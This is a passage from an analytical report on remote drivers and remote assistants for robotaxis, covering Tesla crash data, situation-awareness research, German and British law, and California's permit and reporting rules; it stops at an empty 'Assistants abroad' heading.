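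Motorhead's comparison with other companies has a similar weakness. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a person driving remotely. But both companies say their staff don't drive the cars remotely, so the lack of such reports doesn't show how well people drive from a distance.

Tesla's own statements allow a rough comparison of crash rates with and without remote drivers. By Motorhead's figures, Tesla's driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles up to the end of September 2026 and had 24 reported crashes. Three involved remote drivers. That leaves 21 others, or about one for every 95,000 miles. To match that rate, remote drivers would have needed to cover about 286,000 miles. At 10 miles an hour, Tesla's top speed for remote driving, that would take more than 28,000 hours, equivalent to nearly five cars under remote control day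 and night since the driverless service began in January.

Tesla calls remote driving rare, so the true distance must be far smaller, and the crash rate per mile far higher than the software's. The remote drivers don't deserve the blame for all of the difference, because they drive only the stretches where something has already gone wrong, often through tight gaps, while the software's miles include long runs on clear roads. A fair test, which nobody has published, would compare a remote driver with a field worker who gets into the same car and makes the same manoeuvre.

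The small amount of damage isn't very reassuring either, because all five objects were stationary, and a pedestrian can walk in front of a car. Two of the collisions would have been serious if the car had hit a pedestrian instead of a fence or a barricade. The three most recent crashes happened at 2 miles an hour or less, and a car at 2 has a sixteenth of the energy it has at 8, but even a car that slow can injure somebody who has fallen in front of a wheel.

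### Joining in the middle of a scene

A remote driver has to build situation awareness from pictures on a screen. *Updating Our Understanding of Situation Awareness in Relation to Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), by Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, is an early framework for this problem. They argue that existing models of situation awareness need revision because they don't allow for a driver outside the vehicle.

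A remote driver may not see the ground right beside the car, either because the cameras don't cover it or because it appears in a separate window that the driver isn't looking at. A person in the car can lean forward or open the door to check, which might have revealed the stump in Tesla's Houston crash.

Depth is also hard to judge on a flat screen. Both eyes see the same picture, and moving the head doesn't shift near objects against far ones, as it would in the car. The remote driver has to rely on size and perspective, and wide-angle lenses distort both, making nearby things look further away. This matters much more when squeezing past a parked SUV than on an open road. At 0.4 miles an hour, the Dallas car would have moved only about 9 centimetres in half a second, so a misjudged gap seems a likelier cause than delay.

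A remote driver also can't feel the car move and has to notice a bump on video, probably without hearing the tyres. In the July 2025 crash, someone in the driver's seat would have felt the front wheels hit the kerb and might have braked before the fence. The remote driver may also have missed whatever made the car stop.

In a separate experiment, Mutzenich's team asked ten people to watch eight videos of driving on motorways, A-roads, rural roads and residential streets. When each video stopped, they described what was happening and what might happen next. They switched back and forth between describing and predicting, so a fixed sequence of perceiving, understanding and predicting doesn't describe very well how people take in a remote scene. The experiment was small and involved no driving, so it can't show how well the participants would have controlled a car.

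In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter measured how long people need to understand a traffic scene. The study was about drivers of automated cars, but its 34 participants watched animated traffic on a monitor, much as a remote operator does. Each person saw 24 clips of a three-lane road, lasting 1 to 20 seconds. They then marked the other cars' positions on an overhead view and indicated how fast each was going relative to their own car.

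Participants placed the cars more accurately after watching longer clips, but this improvement levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds. Their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A remote operator might therefore know where the surrounding cars are well before knowing which ones are catching up.

Drivers sitting in the car often act much sooner than that. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews research on takeover time, measured from the car's request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. It cites an analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, although the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another dataset, of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

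These figures are a poor guide to remote operators, who may still be connecting and have been studied much less. Heavy traffic slows even drivers who are in the car. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers without another task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Some people also take much longer than the average.

A driver can begin steering after two or three seconds but may need about ten to learn where the surrounding cars are. A company that measures only takeover time would therefore count a quick start as a success even if the operator hasn't yet noticed the barricade.

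Tesla requires remote drives to begin from a standstill, so operators have time to check every camera view and replay the video. Doing so might also have helped at the Austin school bus, and in Houston it would have had almost no downside. It would be less useful for avoiding a stump that no camera could see, and it doesn't help an operator judge the gap beside an SUV once the car is moving.

### Ways of sharing the driving

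A remote operator can free a stuck car by taking over the steering. Researchers have developed several other methods, which leave different parts of the job to the vehicle.

| Method | What the person does | What the car still does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Carries out the commands | The person misjudges a gap or corrects too late |
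| Drawing a path | Marks points or a line to follow | Follows the path and brakes for what it detects | The path crosses something the car can't detect |
| Choosing a path | Picks one of the car's proposals | Plans and drives | No proposal is good, or the person approves one out of habit |
| Correcting perception | Tells the car that an object is harmless or an area is drivable | Plans and drives | The person dismisses a real obstacle |

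There are also mixtures. In shared control, the person steers but the car can adjust or block an input that would cause a collision.

Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) compared such methods in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to Solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*. Experts at a workshop rated the methods on a selection of situations where automated vehicles get stuck. No single method suited them all, so the result was a set of methods that together cover a wide variety of situations. That seems right, since correcting the car's perception is quick when a plastic bag is blocking a lane but useless when the planning software has failed. The ratings are expert opinion, though, and the workshop did not measure how often remote operators using each method hit something.

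In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024), Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer used a small model vehicle to compare a steering wheel with two methods of setting the path and speed separately, one using a mouse and keyboard and the other a touchscreen. Participants preferred the separate controls but took longer with them than with the wheel. Taking longer matters little when a car has already stopped somewhere harmless, so a slower method that people find easier is a good choice in that situation. However, a model vehicle can't reproduce the pressure of real traffic.

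Several companies already use the methods in the middle of the table. Zoox's remote assistants, whom it calls tacticians, can suggest a path. May Mobility's remote assistants can suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle proposes.

Of Tesla's crashes, the collision with the barricade is the one these methods would have been most likely to prevent. If the car could detect the barricade, it would have braked when given a path through it. The methods might also have prevented the crash into the fence, because a system that plans its own route would be unlikely to propose one over a kerb. In Houston, a remote assistant might have drawn a path across the grass and the car might have hit the same stump, since it would have had no better view of the stump than the person did. Choosing among the car's own proposals might have avoided the grass, but the car might also have had no route to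 propose.

In Dallas, the car had stopped between a concrete mixer and an SUV, and the remote driver who took over hit the SUV. The reports don't give the reason for the stop, but the software may have correctly calculated that the gap was too narrow. As with the Austin school bus, a remote driver can make a mistake by moving a car that was waiting safely. Showing the car's estimate of the gap on remote drivers' screens would at least warn them of any mismatch with their own judgment.

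Remote driving should therefore usually be the last resort, which Tesla says is its policy. The car should first propose its own paths, then follow one that a remote assistant draws, and accept direct steering only if both fail. But these steps take time, and they don't solve cases where the car won't follow any path because its sensors detect an obstacle that isn't there, and a person has to overrule them.

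Even when a remote operator is driving directly, the car should normally still be able to brake on its own. If it can still detect people and solid objects, there is little reason to let the operator drive it into them at 9 miles an hour. The operator could switch this protection off for a false obstacle, such as a patch of steam, after checking it with a second camera. The car could then move forward at 1 or 2 miles an hour.

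### When remote driving is the better choice

Remote driving is worth the risk when it does less harm than waiting for someone to reach the car. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one remote drive in 50 ends in a scrape that does 20 units of harm, and one in 1,000 ends in an injury that does 1,000 units. The expected harm per drive is then 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 units.

On a dead-end road with no traffic, a stopped car might cause 0.02 units of harm a minute. A remote drive would have to save 70 minutes of waiting to be worthwhile, so Tesla could have sent a field worker to the Houston car instead. On an ordinary quiet street, at the earlier rate of 2 units a minute, the drive only has to save 42 seconds. If the car is blocking a fire engine and causing 50 units of harm a minute, the drive only has to save two seconds. The comparison assumes the car has already rejected every path it might drive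 by itself.

Remote driving also suits cars that block fire engines because the car usually has to move only a few metres, and a firefighter standing beside it can see the kerb and the bumper. If the operator can hear the firefighter through the car's microphones, the firefighter can describe much of what the cameras miss. But this requires an operator who is free to answer. In San Francisco, dispatchers waited on hold while a Waymo blocked a fire crew, and remote driving would not have helped unless someone was available to do it.

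A railway crossing leaves even less time. American rules require crossing signals to give at least 20 seconds' warning of a through train. Suppose a stalled robotaxi has to move 15 metres to clear the tracks. At 2 miles an hour this takes about 17 seconds, which leaves the operator three seconds to connect, look and start. At 10 miles an hour, with gentle acceleration, it takes about five seconds, which leaves the operator 15 seconds.

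Fifteen seconds is barely enough time for a remote driver who joins only when the lights begin to flash. The car should request a remote driver as soon as it gets stuck on a crossing, whether or not a train is coming, and that request should take priority over all others. Meanwhile, staff should tell any passengers to get out and call the railway's emergency number, which is posted at the crossing. The remote driver may be unable to move the car if traffic is blocking the way out, so it is better still for the car not to enter a crossing until there is room on the far side.

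A single speed limit doesn't suit both a railroad crossing and a dead end. A limit of 2 mph would have greatly reduced the force of Tesla's first two crashes, but it could leave a car on the tracks when a train arrives. Tesla could make 2 mph the normal limit and allow 10 mph only when the operator declares an emergency, with a supervisor reviewing each use afterwards. The operator might still hit a barricade while getting a car off the tracks, but that would be better than leaving it in the path of a train.

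## Germany and Britain: laws that define the remote person's role

German law distinguishes between steering a car remotely and supervising an automated one, whereas Tesla's crash reports mark the automated driving system as engaged even when a remote driver was steering. Under German law, a person who steers a car remotely is its driver and has a driver's liability. A person who only approves or suggests an automated car's actions is a "technical supervisor", and the car has no driver.

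The two roles come from separate sets of rules. Germany's autonomous-driving Act took effect on 28 July 2021, and the ordinance that completes it took effect on 1 July 2022 (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, draft *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung*, 2024). The remote-driving ordinance followed on 1 December 2025.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 provisions are sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act. They apply to vehicles that can drive in an approved area without a driver or constant monitoring by a supervisor. The federal government's law website, Gesetze im Internet, gives their current wording, as amended up to May 2026, in *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909).

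Suppose the taxi behind the parked lorry can get past only by crossing a solid line. Crossing it would break a traffic rule, so the taxi must first reach a minimal risk condition by itself. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the scene. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. A supervisor who can't tell whether both conditions are met has no duty to approve it, which gives the "unsure" answer a legal basis.

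If something else prevents the vehicle from driving on, the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle carries out by itself. Either way, the supervisor decides on a manoeuvre. In Austin, the remote assistant only had to answer a question about the bus's signals. A German supervisor might have misread the same picture, but would have had to consider whether it was safe to pass.

The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and go to a minimal risk condition. Germany makes this a technical condition for approval, whereas American companies gave Senator Markey much the same assurance voluntarily. As in Austin, though, the check helps only if the vehicle detects the danger.

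German law defines the minimal risk condition more narrowly than SAE International does. The vehicle must stop in the safest place possible, turn on its hazard lights, and protect passengers and everyone else nearby as much as possible. It must do this when it reaches the limits of its system or its approved area, when a fault impairs its driving, or when it loses its radio link. A car that stopped in a fast lane, as Baidu's did in Wuhan, would comply only if it could not have reached anywhere safer.

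The supervisor must contact the passengers immediately after such a stop. That duty would have mattered to the Wuhan passenger who kept calling customer service and got no answer.

The supervisor and the passengers can switch off the automated driving at any time, but the vehicle may still move afterwards, because it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, possibly by driving to a safer place. If a person is trapped underneath, as in the Cruise collision, it is safest for the car to stay where it is, but a car that hasn't detected the person could respond to the switch-off by pulling over. The supervisor therefore also needs a "do not move" command, which the Act neither requires nor rules out.

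### Staff, areas and records

The Act makes the keeper (the person or company that runs the vehicle, usually its owner) responsible for maintaining it and making sure someone performs the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must offer training, show that the radio link is secure enough and protect the vehicle against attacks. The Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves vehicles, can demand proof of a supervisor's professional qualifications.

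The keeper also proposes the operating area, which a public authority must approve. The implementing ordinance, Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires the application to include a criminal record certificate for each supervisor and extracts from the registers of driving licences and traffic offences. The keeper must prove that supervisors can release manoeuvres and switch off the automated driving at any time, anywhere in the area, which in effect requires radio coverage. The authority must also find that the vehicles would not seriously endanger people beyond the normal risk of local traffic.

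The San Francisco power outage would have tested these rules in two ways. First, the Road Traffic Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, so a keeper could meet its conditions on an ordinary day and still have a long queue of vehicles waiting for help in a blackout. Second, the ordinance requires authorities to ignore unforeseeable circumstances, such as those caused by force majeure, when they decide whether an area is suitable. A city-wide power failure might count as unforeseeable, although a regulator could reasonably argue that cities lose power often enough for a company to plan for it.

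Germany's record-keeping rules are stricter than any the American companies have accepted voluntarily. The keeper must store 13 kinds of data, including how often and when supervisors approved manoeuvres, the latency and bandwidth of the link, and every command sent to the vehicle from outside. The vehicle records these data whenever a supervisor intervenes, and in crashes, near misses, unplanned swerves and disruptions. Someone injured in a crash can demand the relevant data from the keeper, so after a collision like those in the American cases, a victim could find out, without waiting for a federal investigation, whether a remote person had approved the movement.

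### Germany's remote drivers

Germany's ordinance on remote driving, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), runs until 30 November 2030. *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes it as a five-year trial under uniform national rules.

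A remote driver counts as the driver for as long as they are controlling the car or are required to. The second half of that definition matters, because a driver who looks away from the screen remains responsible. The main requirements for the job are:

- **Employment and location.** The driver must be an employee of the car's keeper. Both the driver and the equipment must be physically in Germany.
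- **Experience.** The minimum age is 21, with at least three unbroken years on a European Union, European Economic Area or Swiss licence for that class of vehicle. More than three penalty points rule a person out.
- **Fitness.** Drivers must meet the medical standard for carrying passengers and take a breath test for alcohol before each shift.
- **Training.** The course covers delay and how to compensate for it, faults in the video, sickness caused by screens, and taking over and returning control.
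- **Workload.** A driver may drive only one vehicle at a time, and the usual limits on driving hours apply.

The keeper must continually check each driver's performance by accompanying drives, recording them, or testing the driver in a simulator. This is a better safeguard than a single training course, because in the Las Vegas study the remote drivers with the least experience needed the most interventions.

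The location rule would prohibit an arrangement like Waymo's, in which staff abroad help cars in the United States, if those staff drove the cars. A driver in the same country is easier for the police and courts to reach. Distance also adds delay, but the ordinance regulates delay separately, so enforcement seems the stronger reason for the rule.

Some of the equipment rules address the weaknesses that Tesla's remote drivers may have faced. For cars and light vans, the screens must show a forward view at least 210 degrees wide and 40 degrees high. If the driver can't clearly see the edges of the vehicle, the display must mark them. The workstation must play sounds from around the vehicle so that the driver can tell where they come from, and the driver can't turn the sound off.

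The car also needs an emergency braking system that is separate from the system for safe stops. Emergency braking systems are designed mainly for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so one might not have braked for Tesla's fence or tree stump. But it would provide some protection if a remote driver overlooked a person.

### A limit of 0.2 seconds

The delay limit covers the time video takes to get from camera to screen (glass-to-glass latency) plus the time a command takes to get from a control, such as the steering wheel, to the part of the car that carries it out. If the total exceeds 0.2 seconds, the driver gets a warning and must slow down.

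Germany's 0.2-second limit doesn't include the time the car takes to carry out the command. The research car in Luxembourg had an end-to-end latency of about half a second over 5G, but more than half of that was the steering actuator's response. Under the German definition, its delay would be roughly 0.23 seconds, slightly over the limit. Two cars could therefore both meet the limit while one responds a quarter of a second later than the other. The limit doesn't rule out a very slow actuator, though the approval process also requires a safety case for the whole system, which ought to catch one.

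When the delay is too long, the workstation calculates a lower speed at which the car travels no further during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 / measured delay.

At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the new speed is 40 km/h. If the delay is still 0.25 seconds when the car reaches 40, the workstation repeats the calculation, and the speed drops to 32 and then to about 26. Read literally, the rule brings a car with a persistently slow link almost to a standstill.

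This rule is much stricter than stopping distance alone would justify. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a driver at 50 km/h could offset the extra 0.05 seconds of delay by slowing to about 49 km/h. The stricter rule may still be sensible, since delay also makes steering less stable, and a link that stays slow may be about to fail. But a remotely driven car that keeps losing speed on a road where everyone else is doing 80 km/h becomes a hazard itself. The ordinance addresses this only by requiring the driver to slow down in a way that is safe in the traffic.

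The overall speed limit is 80 km/h, even on the autobahn, where the car also needs a lane-keeping system. The keeper needs approval from the Federal Motor Transport Authority for each vehicle and from the state authorities for its operating area. The state authorities can require a safety driver or ban passengers for an initial period.

If the connection breaks, the car must detect this and reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering other people. J3016 is less demanding. Brettin and colleagues point out that it treats a remote driver's lost connection as a matter for a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in lane, which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

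In Germany, the car may perform the manoeuvre with less automation than the Road Traffic Act normally requires of an automated driving function. That makes the system easier to build, but simply braking in a straight line would be hard to reconcile with the duty not to endanger others. Once the car has stopped, remote driving can't resume until somebody has identified and fixed the cause. Passengers and the remote driver each have an emergency switch that triggers the same kind of stop.

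### Driving the whole way

Vay, a Berlin company, rents out electric cars that a remote driver delivers empty. The customer drives the car normally, and a remote driver takes it away at the end of the rental. Shi and colleagues call this continuous remote driving, because the remote person drives the whole trip and no automated driving system is active or available.

A continuous remote driver is already driving when a difficult scene begins, so they don't have to take over in the middle of it. When the car reaches a lorry parked in its lane, the remote driver has been watching the street for several minutes and may have seen the lorry from a distance. A Tesla remote driver, by contrast, starts with a stuck car and has to work out how it got there. Continuous driving still involves handovers, but these happen between two people while the car is parked at the kerb. The German ordinance requires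 the remote driver to confirm readiness before starting and the remote equipment to have no influence on the car when switched off.

In exchange, a car with a remote driver throughout depends on the link for the whole trip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a connection fails once in 100 hours of use. A robotaxi that needs a remote driver for one minute in each hour would lose the connection during remote driving once in 6,000 hours on the road. The car that is always driven remotely would lose it once in 100 hours, 60 times as often.

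A failure would be more dangerous for the robotaxi, because it would be in a place its software couldn't handle, such as a construction site. The car driven remotely the whole time would usually be on an ordinary street, where a safe stop is easier to automate. Vay's model also reduces the harm because the car is empty while a remote driver controls it. Even so, the emergency-stop system matters much more in continuous remote driving, because the car will need it more often.

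Some evidence about such driving comes from the 183 interventions in Las Vegas, although Ole Hans, one of the two researchers who analysed them, works in Vay's operational safety department. Those cars had safety drivers, so the study can't show the crash rate for cars with nobody on board.

Germany's trial should provide better figures. Every keeper must pay for an independent research project on how remote driving affects traffic safety and the drivers. The project must produce a report each year and a final one 36 months after the car's registration. The authority must withdraw approval if the keeper doesn't carry the project out. For cars registered in the first months, the final reports would be due around the end of 2028 or early 2029, in time to influence the rules that replace the ordinance in 2030.

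A robotaxi company that wanted a remote driver only for emergencies would probably need approval under both German regimes, because the remote-driving ordinance leaves the rules on autonomous vehicles unchanged. That is a heavy burden for a tool that might move a car ten metres, but it would prevent a company from using "rescue" driving to avoid the rules for remote drivers.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

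Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, a self-driving vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. Its own equipment must control it, and nobody may be monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A remote assistant may still answer occasional questions, but a vehicle that is safe only because someone at a screen is ready to brake does not count as self-driving.

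Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, typically its manufacturer or software developer, responsible for ensuring that it keeps passing the test. The Act requires safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This sounds more demanding than the German comparison with normal local traffic, which includes careless drivers, but both standards leave a lot to the regulator's judgement.

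The Act distinguishes between two kinds of automated journey. In the first, a "user in charge" sits in the vehicle and could drive it. While the automation is on, that person can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives. The vehicle may issue a transition demand, which is a request to take control within a set period, during which it must keep driving itself. If the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must still deal with the situation safely, but the user's immunity ends when the period expires.

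When there is no user in charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey. Its remote staff don't receive transition demands, because the Act addresses those to a person in the vehicle. This is sensible given how long people need to understand a scene on a screen. A vehicle that could stay safe only if a remote person took over within ten seconds should not be on the road without a user in charge.

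The Act didn't create a licence for remote driving, although the Law Commission of England and Wales had advised the government on the subject in February 2023. The Commission found that existing law neither clearly allowed nor clearly banned driving from out of sight of the vehicle. It recommended banning this unless a safety driver was on board or the company had special permission, and introducing a full licensing system later. It also recommended banning remote driving from abroad, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country. Germany rules out driving from abroad by requiring the remote driver to be in the country.

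The Commission proposed dividing blame more fairly than ordinary driving law does. Remote drivers would be responsible for their own mistakes, like any other driver, but the company would be responsible for connection failures and faulty equipment that the driver couldn't control.

Most of the British system still depends on detailed rules that the government has yet to settle. In June 2025, the government brought forward pilots of taxi and bus services without a safety driver to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme. It planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. In December 2025, it asked for evidence on how to design the main rules, including those for operators. On that timetable, the first operators will carry passengers before the full licensing system applies to them.

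National law will still determine who may work as a remote operator and who compensates the victim of an operator's wrong answer, because United Nations vehicle regulations deal with the approval of vehicles. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving systems, with a vote by the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations planned for June. The draft would require manufacturers to have a documented safety case and an audited safety management system, and would require vehicles to fall back to a minimal risk condition.

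### Who answers for a wrong answer?

A driverless taxi waits behind the lorry. A remote assistant checks the camera feeds, doesn't notice an oncoming cyclist and tells the taxi to go round. The taxi doesn't detect the cyclist in time either, and the collision causes injuries that cost €6 million.

Under the German rules on technical supervision, the keeper must compensate the cyclist even if nobody was careless. The only general exception is force majeure. The Road Traffic Act limits this liability to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property, so the cyclist can recover the full amount.

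The supervisor's own liability is less clear. The Act makes drivers liable unless they can show that they weren't at fault, but a supervisor isn't a driver. A 2026 paper by the research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, nevertheless lists the supervisor as a new party who may be liable. The cyclist could sue the supervisor, but would probably have to prove carelessness under general civil law, and seldom has reason to do so when the keeper already owes the money. The manufacturer might also be liable if the taxi should have detected the danger and rejected the manoeuvre.

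Now suppose a remote driver steers a car round the lorry and makes the same mistake. The keeper is again liable without fault, but only up to the ordinary limits of €5 million for harm to people and €1 million for damage to property. The remote driver is also liable, up to the same limits, unless they can show they weren't at fault. To recover the last €1 million, the cyclist would have to prove negligence, for which the law sets no such limit.

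Germany doubled the liability limits for automated driving but not for remote driving, although both involve a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat. It is hard to see why a person hit by a remotely driven car should have less protection than one hit by an automated car. The keeper's liability without fault also excludes vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h, unless they are driving autonomously. It would therefore cover a small autonomous van with that top speed, but not an identical van driven remotely.

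If the video froze just before the collision, the remote driver might escape liability by showing that nobody could have reacted. The keeper would still have to pay, since a fault in its own equipment would hardly count as force majeure. The Law Commission recommended a similar division of liability for Britain.

Insurance should cover most of these claims. A remotely driven car can't be registered in Germany unless its policy also covers the remote driver's liability. For autonomous vehicles, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the bill behind the 2021 Act, changed both the compulsory insurance law and the traffic rules.

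In Britain, the taxi would count as driving itself when it hit the cyclist, even though it was acting on a person's advice. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the taxi's insurer pays first, and the cyclist doesn't have to show who was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, which might be the assistant's employer or the software company. If a remote driver had been steering, the cyclist would have to prove negligence, because the Commission's proposal for compensation without fault isn't law.

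| | Who pays without proof of fault | Limit for injuries | The remote person's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, technical supervisor | Keeper | €10 million | Not a driver; fault must probably be proved |
| Germany, remote driver | Keeper | €5 million | A driver, liable unless they disprove fault |
| Britain, automated vehicle | Insurer | None | Not a driver; liable only under general law |
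| Britain, remote driver | Nobody | – | A driver, liable if negligent |

Compensation does little to prevent the next wrong answer, and sanctions against the company do more. German authorities can withdraw the approval of a vehicle or an operating area if people are at risk. The British Act will let the regulator fine companies and suspend or withdraw their authorisations and licences. It also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if the matter involves a death or serious injury. If such a law had applied to Cruise in October 2023, its managers would have had a strong personal reason to tell regulators plainly that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

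## California and the United States: permit rules, disclosure and voluntary standards

Germany and Britain regulate remote operation by national law. The United States has no federal standard for remote staff, so the rules depend on the state. California adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

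### Remote drivers and remote assistants in California

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the requirements for remote staff, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends them to commercial services. According to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it aligned its definitions of the two remote roles with SAE International's J3016 after companies objected to the earlier wording. Anyone who performs even part of the driving task remotely in real time counts as a remote driver.

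| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit in the person's name | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Valid for the type of vehicle, and held for three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash causing injury or death, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No rule |
| Later changes to the record | The state alerts the employer | No rule |
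| Training | Certified for each type of task | Certified for each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company must describe how it reduces the risk | No rule |

Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also follow the same limits on working hours as drivers in the cab, and join a drug and alcohol testing programme. Unlike in Germany, remote drivers can be contractors, and these rules do not require them to be in the United States.

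Both kinds of remote operator must be able to stop the vehicle in its current path and keep it there, with the automated driving system doing nothing further. Germany's Road Traffic Act doesn't require this "do not move" command, which would let an assistant hold a car still if they suspect that someone is under it.

California sets no limit on delay and no minimum number of staff. A company must describe how it decides how many assistants must be available. Its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe) must include the average and maximum latency between vehicle and assistant, and explain how the company tested that its operations can cope with those delays. Aurora and Tesla gave Senator Markey no latency figures, but either would have to give them to the state to run driverless vehicles there. The public might still not see them, because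 companies can ask the state to withhold confidential business information.

Letting companies set their own staffing numbers makes some sense, because the right number of remote assistants depends on how often the vehicles request help. But a staffing process can look sound on paper even if it relies on vehicles requesting help independently of one another, an assumption that failed during the San Francisco power outage.

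### Thirty seconds for the emergency services

Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, requires a voice link between emergency officials near a driverless car and the car's remote staff. For vehicles under 10,001 pounds, the new rules set a 30-second limit on reaching those staff. From 1 July 2026, a company applying for, renewing or changing a driverless testing permit must certify that officials can reach its remote staff within that time, through the car or on a dedicated telephone line. The California DMV describes the 30-second response as a duty of automated-vehicle companies generally.

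San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the outage and spent most of two and a half hours on hold. If Waymo had answered each call within 30 seconds, they would have waited at most fifteen and a half minutes in total.

The person who answers the call must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs, but the rule sets no deadline for any of these. According to SFMTA, when an automated vehicle is in their way, firefighters approach it and try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't reposition the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. The 30-second rule shortens only the second step, speaking to the company.

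The rule also requires the person who answers to have situation awareness of the vehicle. This is demanding because people who join a chaotic scene may need time to understand it. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) roughly estimates 45 seconds or a minute. A company could help by showing the operator the car's camera feeds as soon as the call comes in, although a caller on the telephone line would first have to identify the car.

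Emergency officials can also order a whole fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the company then has two minutes to pass the order on to its vehicles. Under this rule, Waymo would have had to direct its cars away from the fire off Grant Avenue by 5:34 p.m. during the outage, nine minutes before dispatchers phoned about the car blocking the street. That might have kept other cars out of the area, but a car waiting for an assistant's answer might not have been able to follow the order.

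### What companies have to report

Companies testing driverless vehicles must report every "vehicle immobilization" each month. This duty began 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be 26 August 2026 if they took effect on the day of adoption. For each incident, the company must report the place, the time, how long the vehicle stood still, whether remote assistance was tried and how the vehicle got moving again. It must also state whether the vehicle was blocking an emergency vehicle, on railway tracks, or within 50 metres of another stuck vehicle from the same fleet.

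The definition of an immobilization is narrow. It covers only a stop in an active traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes while it waits for an assistant, and then drives on by itself, doesn't seem to count. A report of this kind would have covered only about 64 of Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events during the outage, because the car drove on by itself after the others. The reporting form makes this slightly less clear, because it lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways a stop can end.

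The Public Utilities Commission collects data on the shorter stops, but Waymo claims that its detailed reports are confidential. The Commission opened a rulemaking on robotaxi passenger services, R.25-08-013, on 28 August 2025, and in January 2026 it asked the parties about the outage. San Francisco, one of the parties, has asked it to reject confidentiality claims for stops on public roads and to require companies to give local authorities the number, length and location of these stops. SFMTA warns that similar claims by ride-hailing companies have led to more than a decade of litigation. The Commission is not bound by San Francisco's requests.

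The city's case is strong because anyone on the street can see where a robotaxi stopped and for how long. A company may still have good reason to protect its software.

### The figure that nobody would give

The regular reports in California's testing rules, including the immobilization report, do not include the number of requests for remote help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that he asked seven companies for that number and all seven refused. The office argues that vehicles that often need human guidance are less autonomous than their makers claim, and that the public should be able to judge how autonomous they are.

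Disengagement figures can easily mislead. In his letters to the companies, Markey (2026) cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to "disengage" the driving system about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles for all of 2020. The senator calls the discrepancy unexplained. One possible reason is that the operator counted every time he helped a car, while the official figure counted only certain kinds of takeover.

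California has since dropped its old disengagement reports, which the state's DMV says gave no meaningful insight into safety. A test driver's takeover now counts only if the driver is responding to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably.

Ranking companies by how often their vehicles ask for help could also reduce safety. Koopman warns that such a measure does harm if it pressures a company to reduce requests. The company could improve its figure by raising the threshold for asking, and its vehicles would then keep driving in cases where they should have stopped. Waymo's vehicles may have made no requests when they entered closed freeway lanes, in which case those entries would have looked like successes by this measure.

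The request rate is hard to interpret alone, so a company could also publish the longest waits, the share of answers that reviewers found to be wrong, and the number of times a vehicle should have asked for help but didn't. Together, these figures would show whether requests fell because the software improved or because the vehicles had a higher threshold for asking.

### Assistants abroad

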